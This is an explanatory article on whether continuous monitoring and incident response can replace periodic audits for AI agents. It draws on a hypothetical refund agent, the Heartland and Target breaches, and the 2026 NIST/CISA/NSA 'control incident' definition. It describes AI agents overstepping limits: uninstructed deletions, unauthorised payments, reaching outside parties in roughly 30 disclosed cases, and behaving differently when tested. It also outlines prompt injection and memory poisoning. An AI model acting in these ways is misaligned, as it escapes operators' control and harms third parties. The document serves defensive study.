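# Incident response for deployed AI systems as an alternative to periodic security audits

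## What are security audits and incident response?

Security audits and incident response are two established ways to manage the risk that a computer system will fail or be attacked. In a security audit, an assessor compares a system, or the organisation that runs it, with stated criteria and records a conclusion. Many organisations commission periodic audits, which take place at fixed intervals, often once a year. Incident response means preparing for incidents, detecting them, stopping the harm, repairing the damage and learning from what happened. A bank normally does both. Its auditors usually come from outside and leave after delivering their report, while its responders are on call all year.

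Both practices developed around conventional software, which mostly behaves the same from day to day unless somebody changes it. Companies now also run AI agents, in which a language model plans steps and carries them out through tools such as code, browsers and accounts. An agent may do the same task differently on consecutive runs, and its operators may rewrite its instructions every week. This raises the question of whether a yearly audit still gives useful assurance about such a system, and whether standing incident response could replace it.

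### An AI agent and its parts

An online shop might use an agent to answer customers and issue refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the shop's software sends the message to a language model, along with written instructions to be polite, refund damaged goods, and never refund more than €100 without asking a member of staff. The model produces text, some of which is a request to use a tool, for instance to look up the order. The software runs the lookup and returns the result to the model, which may then request a €35 refund. The software forwards this request to the payment company, which refunds the customer, and the model drafts a reply.

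The AI company that supplies the model is the provider, and the shop that uses it is the deployer. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and instructions. Tools are functions the model can call, here the order lookup and the refund. Memory is information the harness stores and later gives back to the model, such as a note that this customer has already claimed three refunds this year. Credentials are the passwords and keys that authorize the tools to act on other systems. For example, the refund tool holds a key to the shop's payment account, and the model doesn't need access to that key.

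If the €100 limit appears only in the written instructions, the model will usually keep to it, but a cleverly worded message may get a larger refund through. If the harness checks the amount in code before it contacts the payment company, no message can produce a single refund of €500, though five refunds of €100 might still go through unless the total is also capped. A bad refund could also result from a new version of the model, a careless edit to the instructions, a false note in memory or a stolen key.

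### What an audit examines and concludes

An auditor starts from criteria, which may come from a law, a published standard, a contract or the organisation's own policy. The auditor then examines the controls, which are the rules and mechanisms meant to reduce a risk. At the shop, these might include a rule about who may change the refund limit, a log of every refund, and a procedure for closing the accounts of staff who leave. The auditor reads documents, interviews people, inspects settings and samples records, then reports whether the controls meet the criteria and lists any exceptions. A clean report means that the controls met the criteria, but it does not guarantee that nobody will break in.

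Audits differ in how much time they cover. The best-known example is SOC 2, a type of report that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants defined for companies that handle other firms' data. In a SOC 2 Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a specified date. In a Type II report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout a period, commonly three months to a year. Suppose the shop's policy is to close a departing employee's accounts within a day. For Type I, the auditor checks that a sensible procedure exists on 30 June. For Type II, the auditor takes a sample of the people who left between January and June and compares their last working days with the dates their accounts were closed. This is much better evidence, but it doesn't cover anything after 30 June. Continuous auditing, in which software checks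 audit criteria while the system runs, is meant to fill that gap.

People often use "audit" loosely for two other exercises, penetration testing and red-teaming. In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into a system within an agreed scope and a fixed time, then list the weaknesses they managed to exploit. An auditor may accept that list as evidence, but the testers give no opinion on whether the organisation meets a standard. Red-teaming in conventional security takes longer and comes with less warning. The team imitates a real adversary with a goal, such as reaching the payroll database, partly to see whether the defenders notice. AI developers use "red-teaming" more broadly, for attempts to make a model or an agent misbehave by feeding it adversarial inputs, often with no defenders taking part. A red team that coaxes an improper refund out of the shop's agent has shown that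 the failure is possible, but not how often it happens or whether anyone at the shop would notice it.

### How incident response became a profession

In early November 1988 a self-copying program, later known as the Morris worm, spread across the internet and hit about 6,000 computers, according to Claims Journal (2015). No standing body existed to deal with it. William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating the people at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who were trying to identify and stop it. Afterwards they wrote to the head of DARPA and, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team" that would have staff on duty around the clock and serve as a focal point for prevention and coordination.

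The idea survived under a different name. On 14 November Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, ran into Larry Druffel, the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and the two agreed to start a team in Pittsburgh. DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team in December and presented it as a prototype for other computer communities. Others copied it, and by December 2025 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the global association of such teams, had more than 820 members in over 110 countries.

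Written guidance came after the response teams. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its first publication on incident response in 1991, according to the timeline in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026). The guide that most practitioners know, Special Publication 800-61, dates from 2004. *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Scarfone, Grance and Masone, 2008) was its first revision, and two more followed in 2012 and 2025.

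Incident response needs a threshold, because computers record an enormous number of occurrences and almost none of them need a response. Revision 2 of the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012) defines an event as any observable occurrence and an adverse event as one with bad consequences. It defines a computer security incident as a violation, or imminent threat of violation, of security policies, acceptable use policies or standard security practices. Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), uses a definition from a US statute, under which an incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system "without lawful authority", or one that violates or threatens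 to violate law or security policy. Under either definition, a failed login is an event, while a stranger's successful login with an employee's password is an incident, even if the stranger has not yet accessed any files.

### Four phases, six steps and six functions

Cichonski and colleagues divide incident response into four phases. Preparation covers building and training the team, collecting its tools, and securing systems well enough to keep the number of incidents manageable. In detection and analysis, staff decide whether an incident has occurred and how far it extends. In the third phase, containment stops the incident from doing further harm, eradication removes its cause, and recovery returns the system to verified normal operation. The fourth phase, post-incident activity, is a review that feeds into the next round of preparation. Responders also move back from the third phase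 to the second, because while removing malware from one machine they often discover that they must look for it on others.

Many practitioners learned a six-step version from the SANS Institute, a US organisation that trains security staff. *A Practical Example of Incident Response to a Network Based Attack* (SANS Institute, 2017) lists the steps as preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned. Kral (2012) wrote a handbook and checklist based on the same six steps for managers who want to write their own policies. The SANS version differs from NIST's mainly in making containment, eradication and recovery separate steps, which is convenient when different people handle them or they happen weeks apart.

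Revision 3 of the NIST guide made a larger change by spreading incident response across the six functions of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general scheme for managing security risk. Govern (setting strategy and policy), Identify (understanding the organisation's risks) and Protect (running safeguards) support the response, while Detect, Respond and Recover are the response itself. A category within Identify, called Improvement, collects lessons from all six functions at any time, including during an incident. Nelson and colleagues explain that when the 2012 edition came out, incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so a model that leaves the lessons until the end no longer fits.

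| NIST revision 2 (2012) | SANS steps | NIST revision 3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Identification | Detect, Identify (Improvement) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Containment, eradication, recovery | Respond, Recover, Identify (Improvement) |
| Post-incident activity | Lessons learned | Identify (Improvement) |

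"Identification" in the SANS list means recognising that an incident is under way, while "Identify" in the NIST framework means knowing one's assets and risks before an incident occurs.

Revision 3 also leaves out most of the practical instructions in the 2012 version. Nelson and colleagues argue that the details change too often, and vary too much between technologies, to cover in a single static document. They point readers to online resources and to playbooks, which are written procedures that each list the triggers, steps and owners for one type of incident. The 2012 version is still more useful for learning what responders do hour by hour.

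Cichonski and colleagues do not treat incident response as a substitute for checking systems in advance. They warn that weak controls produce more incidents than a team can handle, which makes its responses slow and incomplete. They also suggest that organisations periodically audit the response programme itself, including its plans, tools, training and incident records. In conventional security, then, the auditors' remit already includes incident response.

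### A stolen password, from alert to lessons learned

The 2012 guide has practice scenarios for response teams, including one about a suspicious remote login on a Saturday night. The case below adds invented details to that scenario.

An employee's relative downloads a game onto her home computer. The game contains a hidden program that records keystrokes, and it captures her work password. On Tuesday an attacker uses the password to enter the company's virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection for remote staff, and begins copying files from a server. Nobody notices until Saturday night, when the company's intrusion detection software raises an alert because the connection comes from an internet address on a watchlist.

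The analyst on duty cannot assume the alert is real, because detection software raises many false alarms. Cichonski and colleagues note that an organisation may receive thousands or even millions of alerts a day. She calls in the response team, which compares records from the detection software, firewall and VPN and finds the account behind the session. The same account has connected from the same address every night since Tuesday, so the dwell time, from the start of the incident to its detection, is four days. A responder telephones the employee rather than emailing her, because the attacker may be reading her email, and learns that she is at dinner and has not logged in. The team now treats the event as an incident. It starts a timed log of every step and works out which files the server holds, because that determines how urgent the case is.

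The team then contains the attack. Cichonski and colleagues call it dangerous to delay containment to see what the attacker wants, because the attacker may gain wider access and the company may be liable if the intruder attacks somebody else from its machines. Shutting down a server erases its memory and its list of open connections, so the team quickly copies both, disables the account and then ends the session. If it ended the session before disabling the account, the attacker could log in again. The playbook for stolen credentials names the person who may take a server offline at the weekend, so the team doesn't have to find an executive out of hours.

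Eradication takes longer. While the keystroke recorder is still running, the attacker would capture any new password within hours. The team wipes the home computer, searches the server for anything the attacker left behind, such as an extra account, and checks every other system the employee's account could reach. On a second server it finds another login from the watchlisted address, so it returns to analysis and containment for that machine before continuing.

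To recover, administrators restore the altered files from a backup made on Monday, before the first intrusion. They issue a new password, confirm that both servers work normally, and increase logging for some weeks, because attackers often return to a target they have already breached. The server's software worked as designed when it released files to an account with a valid password, so it can go back into service unchanged once the account is secure.

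Within several days, everyone involved meets to review what happened and when, whether the written procedures were adequate, and what information would have helped sooner. Cichonski and colleagues describe this as one of the most important parts of the work and the one that teams most often omit. In this case, the company learns at the meeting that the attacker's address had been on a public watchlist since Monday, but it refreshed its own copy only on Saturdays. A daily refresh would have cut the dwell time from four days to less than one. The company changes the schedule, requires a second proof of identity for remote logins, and adds the telephone call to its playbook.

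## Do periodic audits suit AI agents?

Periodic audits depend on a system staying stable, like the server in the stolen-password case, which could go back into service unchanged. An auditor examines a system in one month, and customers, insurers and regulators rely on the report for the next eleven. The company QA argues that this doesn't work for AI agents. In a sponsored post on the site of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, it writes, "You cannot rely on periodic review," and supports the claim with two anecdotes. Researchers have made the case more carefully, though some of their arguments are much stronger than others.

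### Changes between audits

Suppose an auditor visits the online shop in January and finds everything in order. In February the provider withdraws the model version the auditor saw, and the shop moves to its successor. In April a developer adds a tool for changing delivery addresses. In June the refund tool's key expires, and someone replaces it with one that also opens the supplier accounts, because that key was already available. By July the January report no longer describes the system in use, although nobody has done anything unusual.

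*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the companies that build the most capable models, but warns that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop of 30 experts, likewise warns that an agent that has passed an audit may come to differ from what the assessors observed because of updates, new tool connections or developers' modifications.

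Conventional software also changes often, so auditors examine the procedure for making changes instead of every version. If each new tool or key needs a test and a second person's approval, and the auditor confirms on a sample that this happened, the audit's conclusion can still hold after the software changes. Such a procedure would probably have stopped the June key. It helps less with changes that nobody at the shop makes. A provider may alter a model without changing its name. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, also point out that people adapt to a system's outputs and use it in ways its designers never intended.

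If flaws appear at random times, only audits find them, and each audit finds every flaw then present, a flaw goes undetected for an average of half the interval between audits. That is about 183 days for annual audits and 46 days for quarterly ones. Reducing that average to one day would require an audit every two days.

These figures understate the wait because audits miss some flaws. If each audit has an even chance of finding a given flaw, the flaw survives one extra audit on average, and the mean wait under annual audits triples to about 548 days. The calculation also leaves out attackers, who search for flaws on purpose, so a new flaw may cause harm within hours. They can also time an intrusion for the weeks just after an audit. An insider who knows the audit date can loosen a control the day after the auditors leave and tighten it again before they return.

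However, assuming random timing understates how useful audits can be, because many flaws arrive with a change and the shop knows the dates of most of its changes. A review in April, on the day the new address tool goes live, would find a flaw in that tool nine months sooner than the next annual audit.

### Unpredictable behaviour

Even an unchanged agent can behave differently from run to run, whereas conventional assurance assumes that a system tested in one configuration will behave consistently in use. Jenkins and colleagues argue that agents violate this assumption by design, and that better testing methods will not remove the problem. If an auditor watches a shop's agent refuse an improper refund, the agent could still approve the same request on another run.

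The auditor can put a tighter bound on the failure rate by running the test many times. Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 independent runs and sees no failures. If the chance of failure on each run is *p*, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^1000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. At 100,000 tasks a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day. The agent may be far better than that, or even perfect, but the test cannot rule out 300. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 300,000 clean runs.

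The calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones in kind and proportion, that the agent doesn't change after testing, and that the tester recognises every failure. A thousand runs of the same ten prompts provide much less information than a thousand different tasks. Vadlamani and colleagues add that conditions drift after deployment, and that the correct answers needed to score a system may come late or never.

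Attackers violate the assumption about tasks the most, because they don't choose their messages at random from those that ordinary customers send. They look for wording that works and can then reuse it. A sentence that no genuine customer would type won't appear in the auditor's sample, yet it might succeed almost every time an attacker uses it. Even if a message gets an improper refund only three times in 1,000 attempts, someone who sends it 1,000 times has about a 95% chance of at least one success.

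Some parts of an agent, however, can be audited without sampling. Jenkins and colleagues see promise in hybrid designs, in which fixed rules in code restrict certain actions and the model decides the rest. The shop's €100 limit is one such rule, if the harness checks it in code. An auditor can read that code and try refunds of €99, €100 and €101, and the findings will hold whatever the model writes, until somebody edits the code. For this part of an agent, a periodic audit works about as well as it does for ordinary software. Whether a customer deserved a €60 refund is still a matter of judgement, so the auditor has to sample those decisions.

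### Other systems

An agent's behaviour also depends on the systems it interacts with. If the shop's agent asks a supplier's agent about a broken kettle and is wrongly told that the manufacturer has recalled the whole line, it might offer a refund to everyone who bought one. This could happen even if each agent had passed an audit on its own. Jenkins and colleagues note that agents behave differently in chains than in isolation, that one misbehaving agent can cause failures in others, and that the logs an investigator needs may belong to another company.

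Brundage and colleagues would respond by widening the audit. They call it an "abstraction error" to examine one component and draw conclusions about the whole, and they want auditors to look at a company's software, hardware and decision-making together. This should work reasonably well inside one organisation. It helps the shop less, because the shop's auditor has no right to inspect the supplier's systems and cannot know which other agents will appear next month.

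A model may also act differently when it recognises a test, which is a reason for auditors to examine records of its real work as well as their own test results.

### The record in payment-card security

The argument so far is mostly reasoning. The best-documented evidence on how periodic security audits perform comes from the payment card industry. In 2006 five card networks founded the Payment Card Industry (PCI) Security Standards Council, which maintains a security standard for every business that handles their cards. Approved assessors audit many of these businesses against the standard, and at the time of the cases below a company had to pass once a year.

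The breach of Heartland Payment Systems, then one of the largest card processors in the United States, is the classic failure of periodic audits. Cheney (2010), in *Heartland Payment Systems*, records the account its chief executive, Robert Carr, gave at a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia workshop. In late 2007, attackers entered the corporate network through a web form whose code, written about eight years earlier, let visitors send commands to the database behind it, a weakness known as SQL injection. They then spent almost six months evading the company's anti-virus software and getting into the separate network that processed payments, where they captured card data in transit.

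Assessors had certified Heartland several times while the flaw existed. The company told Electronic Payments International, a trade publication, that its latest certification came in April 2008 and that the intrusion into the payment system began in May. Given Carr's dates, the attackers were probably already inside the company's corporate network when the assessors certified it in April.

The Heartland case doesn't show that audits go stale. In a statement reproduced in *Three processors breached, all claim to have been compliant* (2009), the company said that assessors had certified it in each of the past five years and that nothing significant had changed after the last audit. If that is right, quarterly audits of the same kind would have missed the flaw four times as often. The even chance of detection in the earlier calculation was too high here, because whatever hid the flaw from one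 audit also hid it from the next. According to Carr, continuous internal monitoring missed it too, and after the breach a specialist investigator needed six weeks to find the cause. He concluded that auditors need a wider scope and should share what they know about attack methods, since criminals had used this one many times in the preceding months. Carr had an obvious interest, though, in stressing that his company had passed its audits.

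The retailer Target failed differently. Assessors certified it in September 2013, and attackers reportedly entered on 12 November with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the theft from press reports and expert analyses. The attackers took about 40 million card numbers, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. Target's intrusion detection software reportedly raised an urgent alert each time they installed the program that sent the data out, starting on 30 November, but the security team did not react. Target learned of the breach only on 12 December, from the Department of Justice. The dwell time of a month was shorter than the 46-day mean wait under quarterly audits, so only continuous monitoring like Target's could have caught the theft early.

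In early 2014 Digital Transactions, another trade publication, referred to a growing list of firms that had passed an annual inspection and then reported a breach less than a year later. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, told Vijayan (2015) that companies had complained of this since at least 2006. She blamed both the standard, whose controls she thought were insufficient to prevent a breach, and the subjectivity of the assessments.

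According to Vijayan, the PCI Security Standards Council holds that breaches happen only to companies that do not fully comply. In a statement on an earlier group of breaches, the council warned that a company without constant vigilance may be "just a change control away from noncompliance". IAPP's *Target Breach Fallout Persists, PCI DSS Compliance Tough to Maintain*, a news summary from about 2014, reports that the telecoms company Verizon found only 11% of organisations stayed compliant from one assessment to the next. That figure is old, but it gives the warning some support and is evidence against treating a certificate as good for a year.

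### Does compliance reduce breaches?

Neither side's preferred evidence can settle this question. If a company passes an audit every year, any breach will happen within a year after a pass, and on average about six months after. This would be true even if audits prevented nine out of ten breaches. A list of breached companies with recent certificates omits the companies that avoided a breach.

The council's argument has a similar flaw. If nearly nine in ten organisations fall out of compliance between assessments, investigators will find lapses at many breached companies, whether or not those lapses did any harm. Investigators also search far harder after a breach than assessors do beforehand. Target, whose certificate was only months old, told investors in its filings that it expected to be found non-compliant, because breached companies nearly always are.

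A better comparison would be between the breach rates of companies that stay compliant and those that don't. Even a large difference would be hard to interpret, because companies that keep up with the standard may also have bigger security budgets and more careful managers, which could account for their better record. The comparison could also hide a real benefit if large companies both comply more often and attract more attackers. Isolating the effect of the audits would require similar companies that became subject to them at different times for reasons unrelated to their security. The payment-card cases don't provide such a comparison. They show that companies can pass and still have serious holes, but not how many breaches the standard has prevented.

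### Matching the audit to the speed of change

The best defense of audits is that they don't have to be annual. Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of an AI company about as often as it changes, and they divide the work into three schedules.

| What the auditor checks | Examples | Rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-moving parts of the organisation | Governance, safety culture, security arrangements, readiness for incidents | Deep review, perhaps once or twice a year |
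| Distinct events and decisions | Training runs, releases, later modifications of a model, serious incidents | Review when the event occurs |
| Fast-moving behaviour | Configuration, drift in the model's responses, patterns of use | Continuous automated monitoring with alerts |

A lead auditor combines the results. Each conclusion comes with the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system, and with criteria for what counts as a material change. After such a change, the auditor flags or downgrades the certificate until someone has reviewed the change. Brundage and colleagues call this live certification and point to precedents such as aviation, where a company that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements has to seek an amendment to its approval.

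For the shop, a certificate might name the model version, the list of tools and the €100 check in code. The successor model in February, the address tool in April and the key with excessive permissions in June would each suspend it. This answers most of the argument about change, at least for changes that somebody can observe.

A "material" change is hard to define. Suppose the shop edits the agent's instructions every week. If every edit counted as material, the certificate would be suspended for much of the year and customers would learn to ignore its status, but if none did, a careless edit could remove a safeguard while the certificate stayed valid. Financial auditors have established thresholds for what is material, but Brundage and colleagues admit that there is no consensus on what should trigger re-certification for AI. They also note that AI systems may change far more often than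 products in other regulated industries, and that their behaviour may shift gradually, with no single event to trigger a review.

The proposal is also expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an audit at the lowest of their four levels of assurance could cost $300,000 to $600,000. The top two levels, which require continuous access and specialised verification, could cost several million dollars a year, and they consider neither feasible yet. Their proposal is for companies that build frontier models, which could afford these sums. Most deployers, like the shop, could not and would have to rely on cheap, automated checks.

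### Continuous assurance and its limits

*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) gives the most detailed design for such checks. It borrows the idea of "posture" from cybersecurity, where companies use software to monitor whether their controls work and compare the results with set thresholds. Lupo and colleagues screened about 19,000 publications and found 13 frameworks for auditing AI, which they scored from 0 to 5 on governance, on the evidence collected from running systems, and on audit method. None reached level 4, which they consider necessary for continuous assurance, on all three. Some frameworks listed risks thoroughly but had no executable tests for them, while others continuously collected technical records but had no standard for judging them.

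TAIP is meant to connect the two. Management starts with a claim, such as that an agent protects personal data. The auditor divides the claim into objectives, ties each objective to a component of the system, lists the risks to it, and assigns one or more pass/fail tests to each risk. Software then computes each test's success rate, combines these rates using importance weights, and compares the result with a threshold. It repeats this at each higher level up to the original claim, which it rates green, amber or red. The company can rerun the calculation on a schedule or after a change, which gives it a series of results instead of one annual report.

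Lupo and colleagues work through an example at a fictitious Australian firm with 2,000 staff. The firm is introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, and PolicyHelper, an agent it built itself. The claim is that the system protects data and resists manipulation. One branch covers leaks of sensitive data, and the other covers misuse of the agent and prompt injection, in which an attacker gets a model to follow instructions by placing them in its input.

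| Branch and its weight | Test | Weight within branch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage, 60% | Files carry sensitivity labels | 35% | 0.78 |
| | Rules stop Copilot summarising sensitive files | 35% | 0.85 |
| | Logs capture every interaction | 20% | 0.95 |
| | Controls stop data reaching outside AI tools | 10% | 0.90 |
| Prompt injection and abuse, 40% | Automated attacks before release | 50% | 0.70 |
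| | Protection against abusive prompts is active | 30% | 0.80 |
| | Access needs a second proof of identity and an approved device | 20% | 0.90 |

The data branch scores 0.85 and passes its threshold of 0.80. The prompt-injection branch scores 0.77 and fails. Their weighted average is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.77, or about 81.8%, which is above the board's 80% requirement. The firm's result is therefore "Green with Exceptions", and someone is assigned to repair the failed branch.

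This is a strange verdict on a system that attackers could manipulate in three out of ten attempts. At that rate, someone who tries ten times has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. A weighted average lets strong scores make up for weak ones, which suits an examination but not a security audit, because an attacker will choose the weak branch. With these scores, prompt injection would have to carry about 63% of the total weight before the overall result fell below 80%. Lupo and colleagues recognise that averaging can mask local failures, and they rely on the recorded exception to keep this one visible. Under a stricter design, certain failures would rule out a green result.

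The evidence that TAIP works is thin in other ways. The firm is invented, and the example uses one company's products. Lupo and colleagues designed the scale on which TAIP reaches level 4, and concede that this could favour their framework. TAIP also relies on the results of the underlying tests, so if a tool wrongly reports that a filter is active, the posture will be wrong too. It is best seen as a careful specification that still needs a trial on a real agent.

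In July 2026 Jenkins and colleagues concluded that one-time certification is insufficient for agents and that they need continuous auditing, but that the techniques for doing it at scale are still at an early stage. This is a workshop's judgement rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the gaps in both proposals. Someone still has to decide how far an agent's behaviour may diverge before it needs a new assessment. The volume of activity may force auditors to use AI to check agents, and that AI would need assurance too. The records needed to audit an agent can also expose intimate details about the people it serves, such as a medical agent's patients.

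Monitoring also requires agreement on what to measure. Vadlamani and colleagues treat continuous auditing as the statistical problem of estimating the risk that a running system violates a stated constraint. They illustrate the difficulty with COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones, while its developer replied that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. Each claim was correct under its own definition of fairness, so an automatic monitor's result would have depended on which definition it used. Definitions of safe conduct for an AI agent are even vaguer than these definitions of fairness.

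Automation can cut the time it takes to discover a flaw from months to minutes, provided that somebody has thought to test for it. The response still depends on people, as it did at Target. If a monitor suspends the shop's certificate at two in the morning because refunds have doubled, someone must find out whether the agent is misbehaving or a batch of kettles was faulty, and must have the authority to stop the agent in the meantime.

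## What counts as an AI incident, and who responds to it?

When the shop's refunds double at two in the morning, whoever receives the alert has to decide whether this is an incident and whom to wake. Conventional security definitions of an incident work well for a stolen password but less well for an agent, which can do damage with its own valid key even when nobody is attacking the shop.

### Attacks on AI systems

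Under the US statutory definition that NIST uses in its 2025 guide, an incident is mostly something that happens to a system or its data. This already covers many attacks on AI. For example, stealing a model from a company's servers is an incident, just as stealing payroll records would be.

In 2024 more than 50 AI experts from government and industry met at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, for an exercise in responding to AI incidents, run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, the exercise covered incidents that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that it enables or creates, or of information stored on any of them. The incident also had to disrupt the AI system's behaviour enough to require intervention.

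In this definition the AI system is still the target, as it would be if an attacker planted a note in the shop agent's memory that made it approve every refund. Nelson points out that attackers can also use AI to deceive people, for example by writing more convincing phishing emails. The victims are then the people who receive the emails, while the AI system itself works normally.

### Control incidents and near-misses

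On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices that includes a definition in which the AI system is the source of the incident. The agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI because a recent executive order requires it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

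An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant actions without instruction and compromise limits that the operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. These limits may be policies, controls or security measures, and they may be implicit. If a shop's agent starts ordering stock from suppliers without being told to, this can be a control incident even if the shop has no written rule against it. Implicit limits can be disputed, however. If a developer tells an agent to tidy up the order records and it deletes everything older than a year, the two sides of a contract might disagree about whether the developer had asked for that.

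A control incident does not have to involve a computer break-in. NIST, NSA and CISA give the examples of agents that make unauthorised payments, contact outsiders or operate physical machinery. The two types can also overlap. If an agent breaks into another company's server on its own initiative, its operator has had a control incident and the other company has had a cybersecurity incident.

The agencies define a near-miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, the agent might send a command to delete the order database, which fails only because the database is offline for maintenance. Nothing is lost, but the shop has learned that the agent can issue such a command and that its key permits it. Under the statutory definition, however, an occurrence that imminently jeopardises a system is already an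 incident. A company that uses both definitions will therefore file some close calls as incidents and others as near-misses, so it should be careful about adding up the totals.

These distinctions may soon matter outside security teams. In National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the lawyer Frances Green expects the new definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and the documents that parties must disclose in lawsuits.

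### The meaning of "uninstructed"

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. In a footnote, the agencies therefore classify actions caused by a prompt injection or by a backdoor planted in the model (hidden behaviour that a trigger activates) as instructed. They do not treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

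Prompt injections and unprompted deletions are worth separating because they need different investigations. After a prompt injection, the shop needs to find out how the attacker's text reached the agent and close that route. After an unprompted deletion, there may be no attacker to find, and the fault could lie in the model, the instructions or the permissions. Counting both together would also make it harder to tell how often agents exceed their limits unprompted.

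Responders learn the cause late. At first, the shop sees only that refunds have doubled. It may take days to find a hidden instruction in a customer's email, or to be fairly sure that there isn't one. A company that waited to rule out an attacker before starting its control-incident procedure would start too late. It makes more sense to begin the same way whether or not an attacker is involved, and classify the incident after the investigation.

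Some cases are mixed. If an attacker's message asks for one customer's address and the agent sends the whole customer list, the attacker directed only part of what the agent did. The definition also doesn't settle how to classify a case where a customer who is neither the operator nor an adversary asks for something the agent shouldn't do. Under a literal reading, the agent's compliance would be uninstructed, even though the agent did what the customer asked.

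In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, raises the broader objection that the October practices are mainly for organisations training or evaluating agents, not for the outsiders those agents reach. Between July and October 2026, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, and in about half of them the agent reached an outside party. These outsiders included the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal, and none of them was training or evaluating an agent at the time. Deployers have a related complaint that the definition leaves out prompt injection, one of their main worries.

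This objection is stronger against the guidance than against the definition. If an agent breaks into a company's systems, the company has suffered a cybersecurity incident under the statute, regardless of why the agent did it, and the TechRadar article itself advises victims to report it as one. A prompt injection that leaks data is also a cybersecurity incident. Victims and deployers therefore already have a term for what happened to them, but they lack advice as detailed as the AI companies now have. A report that counted only control incidents would also miss much of what goes wrong in deployed agents.

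### Three frameworks and their audiences

The October practices are the newest of three frameworks for responding to AI incidents, each written for a different audience. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the oldest, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), in September 2023. It is written for companies that develop frontier models and starts from the concern that some catastrophic risks may emerge only after a model is in use. Its process has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up.

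"Execution" here means applying a deployment correction, which is a restriction on a model already available to users. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a later paper from the same institute, a developer can restrict particular users, limit how often they use the model, remove a capability, forbid certain uses, shut the model down, or combine these measures. The corrections apply to dangerous behaviour, use and outcomes, so a developer can act without first establishing whether there was an attacker.

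The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) has a much wider audience of security leaders, engineers, incident responders, compliance staff and project managers. The coalition is a project of the standards organisation OASIS. The framework covers language models, systems that retrieve documents for a model to use, and agents. It follows the functions in revision 3 of the NIST guide and maps them to the SANS steps, so a company with a response team can extend its existing procedures instead of writing new ones. For the shop, this is the most useful of the three frameworks.

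NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the October 2026 practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies say only that the practices "may also apply to deployers". They group the practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices also build on revision 3, but the agencies made reporting a separate stage. Some of the advice applies to any agent, such as giving it no more access than its task requires. Other parts concern the copying of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), which a shop never holds if it rents its model.

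### Four cases under four definitions

The definitions lead to different results when applied to the same events. Consider four things that could go wrong at the shop:

- A customer's email contains hidden text that tells the agent to send back other customers' addresses, and the agent sends them.
- While looking up an order, the agent deletes the order database, although nobody asked it to.
- The provider updates the model, and the agent begins advising customers to dry the inside of a wet kettle while it is plugged in.
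- Someone uses the shop's chat assistant to write phishing emails to strangers.

None of the bodies behind the definitions has ruled on these cases, so the entries below follow from the wording.

| Case | US statute | CISA exercise (2024) | Control incident (2026) | Coalition for Secure AI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction leaks data | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts the system enough to require intervention | No, because an attacker instructed it | Yes, as indirect prompt injection |
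| Agent deletes a database unprompted | Probably | Arguable | Yes | Yes, as "rogue agentic AI" |
| Model update makes answers harmful | Usually not | Arguable | Usually not | Yes, as harmful output |
| User misuses the model | Yes, if it breaks the law or an acceptable use policy | No | No, because the user instructed it | Yes, as misuse |

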